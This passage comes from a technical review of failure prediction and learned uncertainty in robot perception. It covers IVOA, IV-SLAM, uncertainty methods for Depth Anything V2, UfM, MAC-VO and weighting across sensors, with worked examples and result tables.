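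The experiment doesn't test that expectation. The training and test sets came from separate drives, but both included every type of terrain, so a predictor would score well if it had learned what wet tile looks like in these particular buildings. Rabiee and Biswas later tested their GA-Net predictor in less familiar surroundings.

They also repeated the training with a different perception function, ELAS, which matches every pixel to build a full 3D reconstruction. Only the detector's answers, and therefore the labels, changed. In one scene, both detectors mistook a reflection in the tiles for a hole, but only JPP-C missed a textureless wall. The two predictors correctly predicted these errors, including the difference over the wall. The paper presents this scene as evidence and gives no accuracy figure for ELAS, but the scene illustrates well that the predictor learns one detector's weaknesses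 and not just which images look difficult.

### Where the reference sensor is blind

The Kinect measures depth with infrared light, which sunlight interferes with, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect outdoor data only in low sunlight. Their outdoor results therefore hardly cover glare from direct sunlight, one of the more obvious causes of camera failure. They name 3D lidar as the ideal reference but used the Kinect because it was cheap.

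The gaps can be even larger indoors. In *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation*, Pushparaju, Mattam and Arab (2026) recorded 410 seconds of a university corridor with a time-of-flight camera, which measures how long light takes to return. On average, 45% of the pixels in a frame had no valid depth, rising to 78% in a stretch with many polished floors and glass doors. These surfaces also mislead stereo matching, so the reference depth is most likely to be missing where labels would be most useful for training the predictor.

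This biases the test as well as the training. Suppose a vision system is wrong on 4% of the pixels that have a reference reading and on 20% of those that don't. If 45% of pixels have no reading, the true error rate is about 11%, but the test will measure 4%. A predictor could miss every failure on glass without lowering its score.

Treating a missing reading as free space would be worse, because correctly detecting a glass door would then count as a false positive. Pushparaju and colleagues had a similar problem when they filled the gaps in their depth camera's output with a neural network's estimates and compared the resulting obstacle map with one made from the sensors alone. Any real obstacle that the network added in a gap counted as an error. Of the area marked as falsely occupied, 34.6% lay in such gaps.

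Public datasets have the same weakness. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* that indoor depth recordings have missing regions and artifacts around windows and mirrors. In KITTI, a widely used set of driving scenes, lidar provides depth for only about 5% of the pixels in each image.

Even with a perfect reference sensor, these tests would not show whether the predictions are useful to a robot. Rabiee and Biswas evaluated IVOA on recorded drives and left its connection to planning for later work, which did follow.

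### Finding and naming the causes

Because IVOA locates failures in the image, it can also help debug the detector. The paper clusters the half of the predicted failures in which the predictor was most confident, describing each image patch by 256 internal values from the predictor's second-to-last stage. A two-dimensional plot of these values suggested two groups, so k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, was set to find two. One group consisted mostly of reflections and glare, the other mostly of dark stripes along the bottom of walls.

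The second cause is the more useful finding because few engineers would have thought to check for it. However, the number of clusters came from looking at a plot, and their names came from looking at sample patches. An engineer could test the explanation by covering the stripe along one wall and driving the robot past it again.

More recent work suggests that such tests are worth doing. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built a program that finds regions where a depth network is wrong by a factor of more than 1.25. For each region, it either names a cause or abstains. The possible causes are an object boundary, a thin object, a surface without texture, a reflection or poor lighting. Five people judged 300 of the regions without knowing the program's answers. When the program named a cause, it matched the human consensus 25% of the time, while always giving the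 most common answer would have scored 33%. The raters did not agree well with each other either, so part of the problem is that the causes are hard to tell apart even when the true depth is shown.

On two datasets recorded with real sensors, the "reflection" label agreed with annotations of mirrors, windows and other reflective or transparent surfaces, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.82. On computer-generated scenes the AUROC fell to 0.39, which is worse than chance. The program had mostly learned where the reference sensor fails. It relied heavily on missing depth readings near the region, and computer-generated scenes have none. Reflections do seem to cause errors themselves, though. When Ali and colleagues removed the glossy component of the light from the generated images, the depth network improved most in the regions that had contained the most glossy light.

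The reference depth may also be unreliable at object boundaries. In a test on the small version of Depth Anything V2, a current depth network, only 34% of the failing pixels labelled "boundary" still counted as failures when the program accepted a correct depth up to two pixels away. Most of them were slightly misplaced edges, which could result from misalignment between the camera and the depth sensor rather than an error in the network's output. A failure predictor trained on raw labels like these would probably learn to flag the outline of every object.

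Ali and colleagues also tried to repair the network by using the diagnosis to give boundary regions more weight in further training. Error fell on the weighted training regions, but on boundary pixels in new images it was 0.020 higher (as a fraction of the true depth) than after weighting random regions, a large difference for a network whose average error was about 0.05. The result supports Zhang and colleagues' reply in defense of ALERT that knowing where a system fails may not be enough to fix it.

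### Learned error estimates for current depth networks

Depth Anything V2 estimates depth from a single image. It was trained on synthetic scenes, whose depth is known exactly, and on many real photographs labelled by a larger network. It is much more accurate in unfamiliar places than the networks of a few years ago, but it still fails. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) shows that depth networks of this type wrongly predict three-dimensional structure on flat surfaces with ambiguous patterns.

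The simplest way to get an error estimate is to give the network a second output and train it to predict the variance of its own depth error. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, compared this learned variance with four alternatives on Depth Anything V2. They split the pixels of each image at the median uncertainty and counted how many of the inaccurate pixels, those wrong by a factor of more than 1.25, fell in the uncertain half. A random score would put about 50% of them there. The results for the smallest version of the network, with running times from the indoor data, were:

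| Source of the uncertainty | Indoor rooms | City streets | Aerial images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned variance | 85% | 71% | 24% | 13 ms |
| Learned confidence weight | 37% | 62% | 48% | 13 ms |
| Ten output heads on one network | 70% | 65% | 47% | 37 ms |
| Flipped copies of the image | 60% | 42% | 65% | 40 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 69% | 53% | 67% | 128 ms |

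Learned variance did best indoors and on streets and added no measurable running time. On aerial images it did much worse than chance: the network was more certain about most of its bad pixels than about its typical good ones. Landgraf and colleagues deliberately used the same training settings for every dataset, and they suspect that the large distances in aerial images inflated the training loss. Different training settings might fix the problem, but an engineer would need reference depth from the new environment to notice it.

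For the fourth dataset, the networks were trained on synthetic pictures of household objects and tested on real ones. Learned variance was again the best method overall, but at most 62% of the inaccurate pixels fell in the half it rated more uncertain.

All the methods in the table except the flipped copies change how the depth network trains. A side network leaves the depth network unchanged, which makes it a failure predictor in the sense of the earlier sections. *SLURP* (Yu, Franchi and Aldea, 2021) trains a side network that reads the depth network's output and intermediate activations. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) uses only the image and the finished depth map, so its method also works when the depth network's internals can't be inspected.

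They use the image as an input because it shows local conditions that make depth noisy. They also use the depth map because it can reveal that the network is in an unfamiliar place, where it tends to produce maps unlike its usual ones. Their depth network was a U-Net, an older and smaller design than Depth Anything, trained on the NYU set of indoor scenes. They froze this network and trained a second U-Net on about 3,000 of the same images to output a variance, with negative log likelihood as the objective.

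On NYU test images, the rank correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.53. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.40, and an earlier side network that takes only the depth map as input reached 0.35. Although the side network had trained on images that the depth network had already fitted, its calibration error was close to zero.

The side network did less well on unfamiliar images. Bramlage and Curio mirrored the NYU test images left to right, which preserved colours and textures but made this depth network less accurate. The side network underestimated the resulting errors. Its AUROC for telling mirrored images from ordinary ones was 0.79, against 0.97 for the ensemble, and it also did far worse than the ensemble on street scenes. It became much better at detecting unfamiliar images when artificially altered images, including blurred ones, were added to its training data. The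 gain of 0.13 in correlation over an ensemble may not carry over to Depth Anything, whose mistakes are fewer and perhaps harder to learn.

*UA-Depth* (2026) corrects depth-camera readings for robots that handle shiny or transparent objects. It trains an uncertainty map together with the depth network to match the actual depth errors, but prevents the uncertainty loss from altering the depth estimates. The paper describes the result as aleatoric uncertainty, but a map trained on measured errors should also capture some systematic mistakes, as the predictors of Rabiee and Biswas do.

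A trained network can also provide an uncertainty estimate without further training. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) compares the network's depth map with a substitute reference that needs no true depth. It then calculates the gradient, which measures how strongly the difference would change the network's weights, and uses the gradient's size as the uncertainty.

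Some newer perception functions estimate their own confidence well, which makes a separate predictor harder to justify. *Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?* (2026) describes a stereo network that generates a different plausible answer on each run. Its uncertainty is the spread of ten answers, which requires ten runs per image. On 100 test scenes, keeping the more certain half of the pixels cut the mean matching error from 0.146 to 0.008 pixels. Ranking the pixels perfectly by error would have cut it to 0.005. The drop is large partly because the worse half of the pixels accounts for about 98% of the total error, but the network still achieved 98% of the possible improvement.

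### Disagreement between views

A robot's camera records the same objects many times from slightly different positions, but single-image methods don't use these repeated views. *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) uses them to estimate uncertainty without training a predictor. Its method, UfM\* (Uncertainty from Motion), relies on the fact that correct depth estimates of a stationary object must agree once the camera's movement is accounted for. Rabiee and Biswas used the same fact to label training data, while UfM\* applies it as the robot runs.

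The depth network processes each image once. UfM\* then groups the resulting 3D points into a small number of Gaussians (ellipsoidal blobs). It projects these blobs and the ones stored from earlier images onto the current image, and pairs those that overlap. Paired blobs should describe the same surface, even if the network has placed them at different depths. UfM\* measures their disagreement as the squared distance between their centres plus a term for the difference in shape.

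Suppose the network estimates that a chair is 2.0 metres away. The robot drives half a metre towards it, so the estimate should drop to 1.5 metres, but the network gives 1.9. The two blobs are 0.4 metres apart, which gives a disagreement of 0.16 square metres if their shapes match. UfM\* keeps a running average of the disagreement for each blob, starting from zero. With equal weights, the average becomes 0.08 square metres, a standard deviation of 28 centimetres. UfM\* then assigns this uncertainty to every pixel near the chair, and can add a learned variance if the network provides one.

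Sudhakar and colleagues tested the method on 100 recordings from ScanNet, a set of indoor scans, using depth networks trained on NYU. Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. For example, if a network is 90% confident that its depths are within 25% of the truth, but only 70% of them are, the gap is 0.20. A single network with learned variance had a calibration error of 0.24. An ensemble of ten had an error of 0.17 but used 1,857 millijoules per image to estimate its uncertainty. The single network with UfM\* added had an error of 0.13 and used 61 millijoules. The method used 695 blobs for one room, and the blobs took only tens of kilobytes of memory on average.

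The method also works on Depth Anything V2 with no other source of uncertainty. Its calibration error there was 0.14, compared with 0.23 for an earlier version that stored individual points instead of blobs. Individual points can agree by chance in the middle of a region that is otherwise inconsistent. Comparing whole regions catches more of these cases, but it also marks some correct depths as uncertain. The comparison did not include an ensemble of Depth Anything networks or a trained side network, so it doesn't show which method is best for a current model.

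UfM\* assumes that the scene is static and that the camera's position is known. ScanNet's positions come from a SLAM system that used a depth camera, and a robot with one ordinary camera would often have less accurate positions. Sudhakar and colleagues added artificial errors to the positions, and the method still worked well as long as the errors were modest. It also ran at 30 frames a second on a miniature car with a Raspberry Pi computer, where it flagged a stack of cubes for which the learned variance had been too low. That trial measured speed and energy use, not the effect on the car's driving.

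The more basic limit, which also affects labels from consistency over time, is that persistent mistakes produce little disagreement. If the network makes every distance 20% too long, it puts the chair at 2.4 metres when it is 2 metres away, and at 1.8 metres after the robot drives half a metre towards it. UfM\* predicts 1.9 metres for the second estimate, so the disagreement is only 10 centimetres although that estimate is 30 centimetres too long.

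The same thing happened on a large scale when the indoor networks processed forests, city streets and driving scenes. Almost none of their depths were accurate, yet the uncertainty stayed low for both UfM\* and the ensemble. Disagreement cannot exceed the range of depths the network predicts, and a network trained only on rooms may place everything within a few metres. A predictor trained on labels from a reference sensor can learn such consistent mistakes, as IVOA did with reflections in tile, if the sensor can measure the surface and someone has driven the robot there.

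## Runs with and without the predictor: visual odometry and SLAM

A failure predictor can agree well with a reference sensor and still make no difference to the robot's estimates. To measure its effect, researchers run the same program on the same recordings with and without the predictor's output. SLAM suits this test because it combines hundreds of image points in every frame, so it can respond to a predicted error by giving some points less weight, without stopping the robot.

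### Bundle adjustment and equal trust

A SLAM program's front end finds distinctive points, called features, in each image and matches them with points in the map. Its back end then calculates the camera's path and corrects the map, mainly by *bundle adjustment*. The calculation starts from a rough guess of every camera pose and every map point's position. It projects each map point into the images where the front end found it and measures the reprojection error ε. It then shifts all the poses and points a little at a time to minimize the sum, over all observations, of

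L(εᵀC⁻¹ε).

The covariance C is the expected spread of errors for that observation. L is a loss function that can limit the influence of very large errors.

C therefore sets how much weight the program gives each observation. Suppose one feature indicates that the image has shifted 10 pixels and another indicates 14. With equal weights, the best estimate is 12 pixels. If the expected error is 1 pixel for the first feature and 3 pixels for the second, the first gets nine times as much weight and the estimate is 10.4 pixels.

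Conventional programs almost entirely ignore what a feature is when they set C. *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (Cioffi and Scaramuzza, 2026) describes the rule in ORB-SLAM3. The program looks for corners at eight image resolutions, each lower than the last by a factor of 1.2, and gives less weight to those found at lower resolutions. Two corners found at the same resolution get the same weight, even if one is on a brick and the other is on the edge of a passing shadow.

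This amounts to assuming that all the errors come independently from one distribution. Rabiee and Biswas (2020) object in *IV-SLAM* that errors vary more for features in low-contrast or repetitive regions than for sharp, distinctive corners. SLAM programs have defences against bad matches. ORB-SLAM3, for example, uses a loss function that grows more slowly for large errors, and four times during an adjustment it discards features whose errors are improbably large. These defences can miss features that glare or blur has shifted by a few pixels, because the errors are too small to be obvious outliers.

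### How IV-SLAM makes its training data

IV-SLAM adds a failure predictor that estimates how badly the SLAM program is likely to locate a feature in each part of an image. The predictor's labels come from consistency over time, measured by the reprojection errors of the program's own runs.

The SLAM program first processes a recorded drive. For each matched feature, the labelling program calculates εᵀC⁻¹ε, the squared error relative to the expected error. A feature 3 pixels from its predicted position, with an expected error of 1 pixel, gets a value of 9. The labelling program skips any frame in which the estimated camera pose differs too much from the pose estimated by a lidar-based SLAM system.

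The values exist only where there are features, and they are noisy. Five features on the same glossy floor might have values of 9, 7, 0.5, 8 and 6, the third small only by chance. A Gaussian process smooths these values and fills the gaps between them. At each point of a coarse grid, it estimates the value from the surrounding features, giving nearer ones more weight. The third feature's location therefore gets a high value like its neighbours. The program then enlarges the grid to the size of the image to produce a *cost map*.

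The predictor is a convolutional network that uses an image segmentation design with a small, fast encoder, MobileNetV2. It takes one camera image and gives every pixel a score from 0 for reliable to 1 for unreliable. Training minimizes the squared difference between this output and the cost map, but only where the Gaussian process was fairly certain, so blank areas with no features nearby contribute nothing. This probably does little harm, since the SLAM program rarely finds features there.

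Because the network receives a single image, it has no direct evidence of motion. A parked car and a slowly moving one can look the same, so it can at best predict the average cost of features on such cars. Rabiee and Biswas suggest using several frames as a future improvement.

### Choosing and weighting the features

IV-SLAM first uses the predicted costs when it extracts features. It divides the image into equal cells and sets the maximum number of features from each cell in inverse proportion to the cell's total cost. A cell with an average cost of 0.2 may supply four times as many features as one with an average of 0.8. This makes it less likely that most of the features in a frame are bad.

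The second use is in bundle adjustment, through the *Huber loss*. For a squared error s and a threshold τ, this loss equals s up to the threshold and 2√(τs) − τ above it. A feature within the threshold has full weight. Beyond it, the weight falls to √(τ/s), so a larger error no longer means a stronger pull on the solution. IV-SLAM gives each feature its own threshold, depending on its predicted cost c:

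τ = 7.82 (1 − c)/(1 + c).

The squared error of a sound stereo feature should stay below the constant 95% of the time. The paper's formula compares the squared error with the threshold but then uses that same threshold as a limit on the unsquared error, so the weights below use the standard Huber form.

| Squared error | Cost 0 (τ = 7.82) | Cost 0.5 (τ = 2.61) | Cost 0.9 (τ = 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
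| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

When the predictor rates a feature as unreliable, the system still uses it but limits how far it can pull the estimate if it disagrees with the rest of the scene. If the feature agrees closely, it keeps its full weight, so a wrong prediction about it does no harm.

In the example of the robot's shadow, suppose 80 of 100 features lie on the shadow and indicate that the robot has hardly moved, while the other 20 indicate its true motion. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, a feature's strongest possible pull on the estimate is √τ, which is 2.80 for a cost of 0. If all 100 features have this limit, the shadow features can pull with a total of 224 against 56 for the others, so the estimate follows the shadow. If the predictor gives the shadow features a cost of 0.9, their limit falls to 0.64 each, or 51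 in total. The estimate then follows the true motion, although the shadow still shifts it by about 2.6 times the expected error of a single feature. If choosing features by cost also halves the number on the shadow, the shift falls to about 1.3 times that error, so each use of the predictor makes the other more effective.

### Results against ORB-SLAM

Rabiee and Biswas added the predictor to the stereo version of ORB-SLAM and ran it with and without the predictor on four datasets. Two were public, the KITTI driving set and the EuRoC drone set. For each sequence in these two, they trained the predictor on all the other sequences in the same set. They made the other two datasets themselves and deliberately included reflections, glare, shadows and moving objects. One covers more than 60 kilometres driven by a simulated car in clear weather, on wet roads, and with snow or fallen leaves. The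 other covers more than 7 kilometres driven by a wheeled robot around a university campus, indoors and outdoors, during one week.

| Recordings | Translation error, without → with | Rotation error, degrees per metre | Mean distance between tracking failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus robot | 9.20% → 5.85% | 0.555 → 0.511 | 357 → 621 m |
| Simulated car | 18.20% → 12.25% | 0.197 → 0.172 | 313 → 450 m |
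| EuRoC | 5.64% → 4.74% | 0.82 → 0.68 | one failure each |
| KITTI | 0.77% → 0.77% | 0.0025 → 0.0024 | no failures |

The translation error measures drift over short stretches. For the campus robot, these were 2 metres long, so the drift fell from about 18 to 12 centimetres per stretch. In a tracking failure, the program found too few matches to continue and had to restart.

The campus result is the most impressive, but it is based on few failures. At one failure every 357 metres, 7 kilometres would contain about 20 failures, and at one every 621 metres, about 11. The test drives covered only part of that distance. The simulated drives were much longer, so their smaller gain in distance between failures, 44% against 74% on campus, may be the safer figure.

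The drift figures probably understate the benefit. In their 2023 article, Rabiee and Biswas note that they could measure drift only where a program was still tracking. ORB-SLAM lost track more often on the difficult stretches, so more of those stretches are missing from its average.

On KITTI, the predictor had almost nothing to correct. Translation error was slightly lower on five of the eleven sequences, slightly higher on four and the same on two. On EuRoC, the error was higher on four of the eleven sequences, and most of the average gain came from one difficult sequence, V1_3, where the error fell from 14.86% to 7.85%. Without that sequence, the average improves only from 4.72% to 4.43%. The predictor seems to help considerably in scenes that cause errors in ORB-SLAM and to make little difference elsewhere. Tests on easy recordings would therefore show little of its benefit, and an average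 over a mixed set depends heavily on how many difficult recordings it includes.

In two of the simulated drives, the program lost track of its position more often with the predictor (IV-SLAM) than without it (ORB-SLAM). Both drives included fast turns, during which consecutive images overlap so little that few features match. IV-SLAM had rejected the features on the rough asphalt near the car, and the view changed too quickly for it to find replacements. ORB-SLAM kept the asphalt features and continued tracking, but with large errors.

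ORB-SLAM had fewer tracking failures on these two drives, but it may have been worse for a robot. A program that loses track has at least detected a problem, whereas one that continues with a badly wrong position has failed silently. The mean distance between failures doesn't count these silent errors, so it needs to be read together with the drift. A practical system could keep a minimum number of features in each frame, using poor ones when there are no better ones.

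### What the discarded frames leave out

The lidar check excludes from the training data any frames where ORB-SLAM's position was clearly wrong. The check is strict because Rabiee and Biswas used a lower bound for the lidar system's uncertainty, which makes a given disagreement between the two systems look more significant, so the check removes more frames.

The campus drives give some support to the IV-SLAM paper's argument that the predictor can learn enough from frequent small errors. In the example trajectories, features on the robot's shadow and on reflective surfaces led ORB-SLAM far off course, while IV-SLAM stayed close to the lidar path.

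Severe motion blur made both versions lose track on EuRoC's V2_3 sequence. Blur can spoil every feature in an image at once, and dividing all their weights by the same number doesn't change the bundle adjustment solution. More training examples might have let the predictor recognize the blur, but reweighting features would still not have prevented the failure, because the robot needs another source of information about its motion.

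### Learned error covariance, from CELLO to MAC-VO

IV-SLAM's loss function limits a feature's influence but doesn't estimate the expected error in pixels or metres. Another line of work predicts the covariance of a robot's estimation errors. CELLO (2013), by Vega-Brown and colleagues, learned to do this from hand-designed features of the sensor data, and it inspired the lidar study CELLO-3D. Rabiee and Biswas note that CELLO left open how to collect the training data.

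*MAC-VO* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a stereo visual odometry program, also uses a neural network to learn the relevant image features. The network estimates optical flow, which is how far each pixel moves between two images, and a variance for each flow estimate. Because the matching network produces the variance itself, the variance is output confidence and not a separate failure predictor. However, Qiu and colleagues trained the variance estimates on measured errors, using negative log likelihood and synthetic images with known true flow.

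The program then converts the uncertainty in pixels into a covariance in metres. For example, a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels might see a point 10 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right, with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres in depth and 1 pixel in image position. If the point is half a metre farther ahead, it must also be a quarter of a metre farther to the right, because it stays on the same line of sight. The possible positions therefore form a thin ellipsoid along that line, with an uncertainty of only a little over a centimetre across it. A covariance that treated the depth and sideways errors as uncorrelated would lose the accurate information about the point's direction.

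The depth uncertainty also needs correcting at the edges of objects. If a feature is near the edge of a post 2 metres from the camera, and the wall behind it is 6 metres from the camera, a matching error of a few pixels can change the depth by 4 metres. MAC-VO takes the depths in a small patch around the matched position, weights each one by how likely the match is to fall on that pixel, and uses their spread as the depth uncertainty.

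Like IV-SLAM, MAC-VO uses its uncertainty both to choose features and to weight them. It discards candidates whose uncertainty is more than 1.5 times the median for the image. On one KITTI drive, this removed every candidate on a moving vehicle. The limit is relative, though, so at least half the pixels in any image pass, even if the whole image is bad.

Qiu and colleagues tested the two uses separately, which the IV-SLAM comparison did not do. The recordings came from TartanAir v2, a set of simulated scenes that includes darkness and a lunar landscape. The figures are the mean translation error per frame:

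| Choice of features | Weights | Hard scenes | Easy scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Equal | 74 mm | 52 mm |
| Learned | Equal | 68 mm | 51 mm |
| Random | Learned | 19 mm | 6.6 mm |
| Learned | Learned | 14 mm | 5.1 mm |

Most of the improvement came from weighting the features. Choosing better features reduced the error on hard scenes by only 9% when all features had equal weight, but by 25% with the learned weights. When Qiu and colleagues removed the correlations between the axes from the full system, the error on hard scenes rose from 14 to 46 millimetres. Rescaling the covariances within each frame, so that they no longer had a consistent physical size, raised the error from 14 to 20 millimetres.

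However, the equal-weight version is a weak baseline. MAC-VO compares point positions in metres, and stereo depth errors grow rapidly with distance. With equal weights, a point 20 metres away counts as much as one 2 metres away, even though its depth is much less accurate. ORB-SLAM largely avoids this problem by measuring errors in pixels. Some of the drop from 74 to 19 millimetres probably came from giving distant points less weight, which could have been done from the camera geometry without any learning.

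MAC-VO had mixed results against other complete systems. On the hard TartanAir scenes, its translation error was 62% lower than that of DROID-SLAM, a learned SLAM system, but its rotation error was higher. ORB-SLAM3 lost track on every hard sequence. On KITTI, ORB-SLAM3 had an average translation error of 0.026 metres per frame, lower than MAC-VO's 0.042. MAC-VO compares only two frames at a time, whereas ORB-SLAM3 refines its estimates across many frames and corrects its drift when the camera returns to a known place.

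Speed is the main practical limit. The original version processed about two images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a faster version reached 10.5 with some loss of accuracy. The matching network takes up almost all of the processing time. Calculating the covariances takes less than a millisecond, so a robot that already runs such a network can add the weighting with almost no extra processing time.

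### Putting learned confidence into ORB-SLAM3

MAC-VO and DROID-SLAM differ from ORB-SLAM3 in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much learned confidence contributes. In July 2026, Cioffi and Scaramuzza tried to isolate its effect by moving parts of DROID-SLAM into ORB-SLAM3 one at a time.

ORB-SLAM3 predicts where a feature should appear by assuming that the camera keeps moving at the same speed, then searches nearby for a corner that looks similar. The first modified version instead predicts the position with DROID-SLAM's optical flow, takes the closest corner within 2 pixels, and gives all features equal weight. The second also uses the flow network's confidence to weight the reprojection errors. Every version keeps the Huber loss and the outlier test, so any benefit from confidence is in addition to theirs.

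Cioffi and Scaramuzza ran each system three times on 15 simulated sequences from TartanAir and 10 real racing-drone recordings from UZH-FPV. They used one camera and tuned the settings for each dataset.

| | Original ORB-SLAM3 | Learned matching | Learned matching and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TartanAir: sequences with a result | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| TartanAir: average position error | – | 0.48 m | 0.34 m |
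| Racing drone: sequences with a result | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Racing drone: average position error | – | – | 0.63 m |

On TartanAir, the system finished every sequence with better matching alone. Adding confidence then reduced the error on 12 of the 15, by a large margin in an underwater scene with moving fish and in dense vegetation with repetitive texture. The flow network had trained on TartanAir images, so these conditions suited it.

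The racing drone was a more demanding test, with real images and much faster motion. Using confidence doubled the number of sequences with a result, but it didn't consistently improve accuracy. On the five sequences that both modified versions completed, it increased the position error on three, and the average rose from 0.61 to 0.69 metres. It mainly helped by keeping the program from losing track when the matches were poor, especially when the camera pointed down at a floor moving quickly past.

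The version with confidence also rejects matches with a confidence below 0.3 when it adds points to the map. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of filtering and weighting, and a cleaner map could have contributed as much as the weights to rescuing the five sequences. All the ORB-SLAM3 versions eventually lost track on two of the drone recordings, where missing frames left a gap of a tenth of a second, so the errors for those recordings cover only the first 76% and 84% of the frames. The fully learned systems got through the gap by assuming constant velocity, with no visual evidence for their estimates during that time.

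The best fully learned system on the drone recordings, DPV-SLAM, had an average error of 1.08 metres, compared with 0.63 metres for ORB-SLAM3 with learned matching and confidence. On TartanAir the order was reversed, and a related system, DPVO, had the lowest error, 0.24 metres. Cioffi and Scaramuzza conclude that learned matching and confidence explain most of the success of learned SLAM, and that a conventional back end can use both.

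This weakens the case for a separate failure predictor when the matching network already provides useful confidence. The case is stronger when matching is hand-designed. Cioffi and Scaramuzza didn't combine the flow network's confidence with ORB-SLAM3's original matches, because that confidence describes the network's own matches and could be wrong for other matches. IV-SLAM's predictor learns from the original matcher's errors, so it can supply weights that suit that matcher. None of these studies compared the two approaches on the same recordings.

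### Shifting weight to other sensors

When the whole image is bad, a robot can rely more on a lidar, wheel sensors or an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. To weight the sensors, it needs their uncertainties in common physical units. A score that only ranks image features can't be used to decide how much to rely on the camera relative to the wheel sensors.

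*MAC-I²* learns to predict one covariance for the motion estimated from the camera and another for the motion estimated from the IMU. These covariances set the relative weight of the two sensors while the system starts up and calibrates itself. Both adapt to the conditions, so the system can give less weight to a blurred image or an unusually noisy IMU reading.

Other recent systems decide by rule when to trust vision less. *Good Weights*, by Du, Peng and Vela (2025), adjusts the influence of dead reckoning, an estimate of movement from wheel sensors and a gyroscope. It scores vision from 0 to 1 using the number of features detected, relative to a target of 600, and the number matched to the map, relative to a target of 120. Each ratio has a maximum of 1 and supplies half the score. The weight of dead reckoning is then

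α = 0.1 × 10^(4(1 − Q)),

where Q is the score. With perfect vision, α is 0.1. If the program detects 300 features and matches 30, Q is 0.375 and α is about 32. With no features at all, it is 1,000.

Du and colleagues ran a visual SLAM program with and without this addition on 20 indoor recordings with many plain walls. The original program completed 80% of them, and the modified program completed all of them with an average position error of 0.26 metres. On eight further recordings from an office robot, the modified program again completed all of them, more than twice as many as the original. The original program used no dead reckoning, so the comparison shows the combined value of the extra sensor and the rule. Separating their effects would require testing a version with a fixed weight.

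The rule is simple and needs no training data. Du and colleagues chose it partly to avoid modelling the uncertainty of every feature. They also found that position error rose as the number of detected features fell, so a low count is a reasonable warning on plain walls. The rule gives no warning when features are plentiful but wrong. For example, it gives a perfect score to a robot that keeps matching 600 sharp corners in a polished floor's reflections.

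Super Odometry, described by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues in *Resilient Odometry via Hierarchical Adaptation* (2025), combines a camera, a lidar and an IMU. It calculates the uncertainty of each visual feature from the surrounding pattern of brightness, using a formula rather than a learned predictor. It also checks how well the lidar can locate the robot in each direction. In a long, smooth corridor, the lidar can use the walls to measure the robot's sideways position, but they provide little information about its progress along the corridor, so the system gives vision more weight in that direction only.

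If a sensor's contribution stays below 10% for two to four seconds, the system switches it off. Zhao and colleagues chose both limits by experiment. In one test they covered the lidar with cardboard, one side at a time. The lidar's weight fell to 60% in the affected direction. Once the lidar was fully covered, its weight fell to 10% in all directions and the camera's rose to 90%. The largest position error during the ten-minute run was 0.18 metres.

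Super Odometry uses learning in its fallback, a neural network that estimates motion from the IMU alone when smoke disables both the camera and the lidar. Zhao and colleagues trained the network on more than 100 hours of data from drones, wheeled robots, legged robots and handheld devices. While the other sensors work, the system keeps adjusting the network to the robot it is running on. The network also predicts a covariance for its own estimates, but the system still uses the rule to decide whether to switch off the camera or lidar.

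*Online Learning of Robust Legged Odometry with Minimal Exteroceptive Supervision* (Kulkarni, Du and Huang, 2026) uses a similar division for four-legged robots. A small network learns from the visual system's output to estimate the robot's velocity from its joint sensors. A hand-written health score determines when the robot stops relying on vision. Counts of two kinds of visual feature make up 65% of the score, and the visual system's reported velocity uncertainty makes up the other 35%. This uncertainty is output confidence, so a repeated pattern that produces many consistent but false matches could leave both parts of the score high.

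The switch worked as intended in two trials. In one, the robot walked towards a bright window in an unlit hallway. In the other, someone turned off the lights while the robot was spinning in a lavatory. Both times, the combined system's position estimate ended much closer to the true endpoint than the estimate from vision alone. Kulkarni and colleagues had no accurate record of the robot's path, so they could only compare the estimated trajectories with a floor plan.

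How much a correct warning helps depends on how well the robot can track its position without vision. Kulkarni and colleagues tested the joint-sensor network separately on public recordings with known positions, letting it learn for up to 60 seconds before they withdrew the teacher. It usually did well if the robot kept moving as it had while the network was learning. On a 234-metre recording with descending stairs, though, its position error after 60 seconds of learning was 37 metres, compared with 8.7 metres for a conventional model of the leg movements. The researchers attribute the large drift in another recording to stairs that the robot descended only after learning had ended. A robot that switches away from vision at the top of a staircase could therefore lose track of its position on the way down, even if the warning about its camera was correct.

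## Robot trials in which a predicted failure changes the robot's behaviour

To find out whether warnings prevent crashes, researchers have to let the predictor interrupt a moving robot. Recorded data can't show what would have happened if the robot had stopped or turned, because its camera would then have taken different pictures.

### A drone that moves aside

Daftry and colleagues tested failure prediction on a small drone that flew through forest using a single forward-facing camera. Its perception system, a direct visual odometry program running on a ground computer, estimated depth by comparing successive frames sent from the drone. A planner checked 78 candidate paths, each 5 metres long, against the depth map and chose one that made progress while avoiding the trees.

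To label each frame, the researchers mounted a stereo pair next to the camera as a reference sensor and ran the collision check on both depth maps. The label was the share of candidate paths that the single-camera map correctly classified as clear or blocked. If that map missed a trunk blocking 12 of the 78 paths, the frame would score 66/78, or 85%. Depth errors that make no difference to the flight, such as a wrong distance for the treetops, don't affect the label. But all paths count equally, so missing a thin branch that blocks two paths lowers the score by only 3 percentage points, even though the drone would crash if the planner chose either path.

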